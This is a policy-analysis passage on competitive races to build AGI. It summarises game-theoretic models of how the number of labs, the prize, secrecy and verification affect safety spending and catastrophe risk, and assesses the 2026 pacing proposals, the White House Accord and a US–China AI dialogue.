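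Governments could also reduce the number of racers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, less of it goes to safety and more to speed, which is an argument for mergers. Limits on computing power have less predictable effects in their model. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of them on safety. In that case, a cap on chips could delay AGI but make it more dangerous. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda suggests having fewer competitors and giving each more support.

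In Polborn's other model, additional competitors make players less reckless, which is a reason for caution about mergers. Merging American companies would also not reduce their fear of a Chinese victory.

### How much would each company accept to slow down?

Gan estimates how much the prize contributes to a race between three AI labs. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable.

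A lab's hurdle is how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before the lab will accept it. For N labs, this is

Nr + κ(N − 1)p

where r is the monthly discount rate, p is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of the prize. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and p at 0.5, so the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Ordinary discounting accounts for 0.25 of this. Another 0.50 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5. Under a common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

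The table compares several arrangements. Gan's formula for arrival dates supplies the lengths that the paper doesn't report.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06%, two race | 35% (the two racing) | 20 months (the two racing) | 57% |
| Three labs race, each spending 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
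| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that slows down alone achieves only 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a rule for all labs would. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about firms that can credibly commit to slowing down, because rivals should respond by slowing down too. In Gan's model, rivals do slow down, but only from 50 to 35 percent.

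These figures describe a scenario and aren't estimates of the real risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the hurdle for a racing lab falls to 1.7 percent a month. The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over both orders of removing the causes, falls from 65 to 44 percent.

The figure of 7.5 is also weak evidence about motives. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then chooses the value of κ that produces that result. Gan therefore attributes to the contest everything that discounting and shared danger leave unexplained. If real labs hurry because their managers hate coming second, or because they fear a careless rival, this method would still attribute their speed to the prize.

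In the model, one remedy is for every lab to publish its discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because its discoveries would speed up all the others. Labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. But the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also get the technology, so someone racing to keep AI away from an authoritarian state would regard this remedy as a defeat.

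### When racers fear a rival's victory

Proponents of racing often argue that it would stop an adversary from gaining decisive power. *Against racing to AGI* argues that cooperation could also prevent this. A state that only wants to avoid domination should be as satisfied with a treaty that prevents it as with winning, if it trusts the treaty. Verification could provide some of that trust, and a joint project could give both states control of the finished system. Sharing the profits wouldn't be enough, because money wouldn't reassure a state that expects its rival to disarm it.

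The risk also depends on how the states divide the work. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that a race is more dangerous when the risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Suppose a precaution would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points if only the work of the state taking it mattered. If each state's work accounts for half the danger, the same precaution reduces the risk by 5 points but slows the state down just as much. A single project is therefore probably safer than two national projects under an agreement to share results.

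Convincing everyone that the technology is dangerous may not help. Tan predicts that a limited disaster would do little to slow the race, because a shared loss deters nobody in his model. He also predicts that it could speed up players who think they are more careful than their rivals. OpenAI's pauses after its incidents in 2026 are evidence against a strong version of this prediction.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that a higher level of risk shortens the race if stopping removes the danger. If existing systems stay dangerous after development stops, a higher level of risk can prolong the race, because firms have less left to lose. For example, suppose a company can earn 5 immediately by taking a step with a 10 percent chance of destroying its future profits. If those profits are worth 90 to it, the expected loss is 9 and it should refuse. If danger from existing systems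 has already reduced their expected value to 40, the expected loss is only 4 and it should accept. Warnings are therefore more likely to slow companies that believe stopping would make them safer.

### Should rivals know how far each other has got?

Verification lets rivals check that an agreement is working, but it also shows them when they are close enough to overtake each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues study this problem with a model much like the one by Armstrong and colleagues, except that luck also affects who wins. A state's performance k is its capability minus its level of safety, and state 1 beats state 2 with probability

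exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time if m is 1, and 95 percent of the time if m is 6.

When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety to get ahead. The second effect can dominate when m is high, because a small cut in safety can then decide a close race. When m is low, cutting safety achieves less and openness is safer. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, openness becomes the more dangerous condition when m exceeds 6.

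However, that example doesn't show that openness is much more dangerous. If m is so high that the better performer always wins, the chance of disaster is about 49.5 percent whether states know each other's capabilities or only their own. Openness matters more when skill counts for more than cutting safety. Suppose the gap in skill between the best and worst possible states is six times what a state gains by dropping all precautions, enmity is 0.5, and the better performer always wins. Revealing capabilities then raises the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to about 8 percent.

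Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of openness with Sputnik. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American satellite program only after Sputnik's launch, and the United States launched a satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without starting a race with its rivals. But these cases can't isolate the effect of information. Americans may have hurried after Sputnik because of the blow to their prestige, and South Africa's rivals may have had other reasons not to build weapons.

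In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, by contrast, secrecy is the danger because it gives a cheating firm time to build a lead its rival can't close. They therefore favor embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and track its unreleased models.

Openness is therefore most useful while rivals still have time to catch cheating and respond, and most dangerous near the finish, when a small lead may settle the race and it is too late to punish cheating. Tan expects both effects in the same race. A leader can be careful if monitoring shows that its rival is years from deployment, but a laggard that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system first. Tan suggests sharing the prize to prevent this. That should work if the laggard wants the prize, but a laggard that fears domination would need some control over the finished system.

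The evaluators could tell rivals only that a company had kept to an agreed limit, which might preserve trust without showing exactly how close the race was.

### Changing the target or the comparison

If managers dislike losses or care about rank, easier measures might work. A board could replace the target of being first by spring with one of finishing the safety test by spring. It could also stop tying bonuses to release dates and stop circulating rankings that compare the company's models with rivals' models.

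There is very little evidence that any of this would make an organization more careful. Even in the restaurant studies, nobody varied the managers' targets to see what would happen. A new target may change only what managers say. If they still compare themselves with the rival in private, or if investors still reward the company that finishes first, they have the same reason to hurry.

A company could test the idea fairly easily. It could randomly give some product teams a deadline and others a range of acceptable dates, keep their pay the same, and count how many safety checks each group skipped or shortened. The result might not apply to the chief executive's decisions, but it would be better than the current evidence.

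Governments also set targets. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". This target makes first place the normal outcome and second place a loss. If officials are loss averse, that is the comparison most likely to encourage them to take risks.

### The proposals of 2026

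*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July letter, had 1,386 signatories by mid-September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The signatories ask for tools for slowing AI, which could support a common rule. Such a rule would help with both the race for the prize and the fear of a rival's victory. But the tools would only make an agreement possible, and each company would still need a reason to accept it. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies and their profits.

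In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Embedded evaluators would make secret racing harder, coordination within the industry would reduce competition for the prize, and global cooperation would address the fear of an authoritarian victory. These steps come closer to covering the motives he describes than the other proposals do. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support for pacing. Anthropic has since postponed training unilaterally, which is the kind of restraint that achieves least in Gan's model.

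The middle step may be the hardest to carry out in the United States, because an agreement between competitors to slow down could violate antitrust law. Gan notes that the Department of Justice judges joint work on standards case by case, and argues that a limit on research differs from an agreement on prices or output. Legislation would be a safer basis than a private agreement.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, asks each to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still chooses its own speed. If the audits led every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. A common rule with the same spending on safety would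 lower it to 4 percent.

Gan probably underestimates what audits could do. Labs in the model don't value the income from serving customers, so when they use 25 percent of their computing power for safety, they use the other 75 percent for research and none for customers. A real company needs that income, so it might have to move some computing power from research to safety.

The Accord could also reduce the fear that a rival is careless if companies could see one another's audits. But it doesn't require them to publish the results, so a company that distrusts its rivals may learn nothing that reassures it.

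At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have board committees review compliance by the same date. None of these dates limits how fast they develop AI.

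The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, Axios reported, and the American announcement included a channel for incidents. This is the only one of the four initiatives in which the two governments deal with each other directly, so it could do the most to reduce fear of a rival state. But a channel for incidents mainly helps stop an accident from becoming a conflict. It doesn't assure either government that the other won't use a lead against it. That assurance would require verified limits or shared control. The dialogue also doesn't address the commercial race within each country.

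### Would slowing down help the laggard catch up?

A common objection to all these measures is that a leader who slows down loses the lead that allowed it to be careful. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this objection when capabilities are public, because a leader with a smaller lead chooses less safety.

The laggard may also become more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Letting it catch up could therefore remove a reason for its restraint. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same model, a wider gap makes the race safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when it is high.

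The objection is strongest against a long delay by one side. In Gan's model, even the best delay of up to 12 months leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, and 12 months is longer than the average American lead over China, which is about seven months. The objection is much weaker against a slowdown that both sides can verify. If both develop at half speed, a laggard that was seven months behind needs 14 months to reach the leader's current position.

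A laggard has little reason to accept a rule that keeps it behind, especially if it fears what the leader will do. It might more readily accept a limit on how capable anyone's AI can be, which would let it catch up but not go further. Pacing works this way in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The leader gives up its lead, which is safe only if the follower also stops at the limit.
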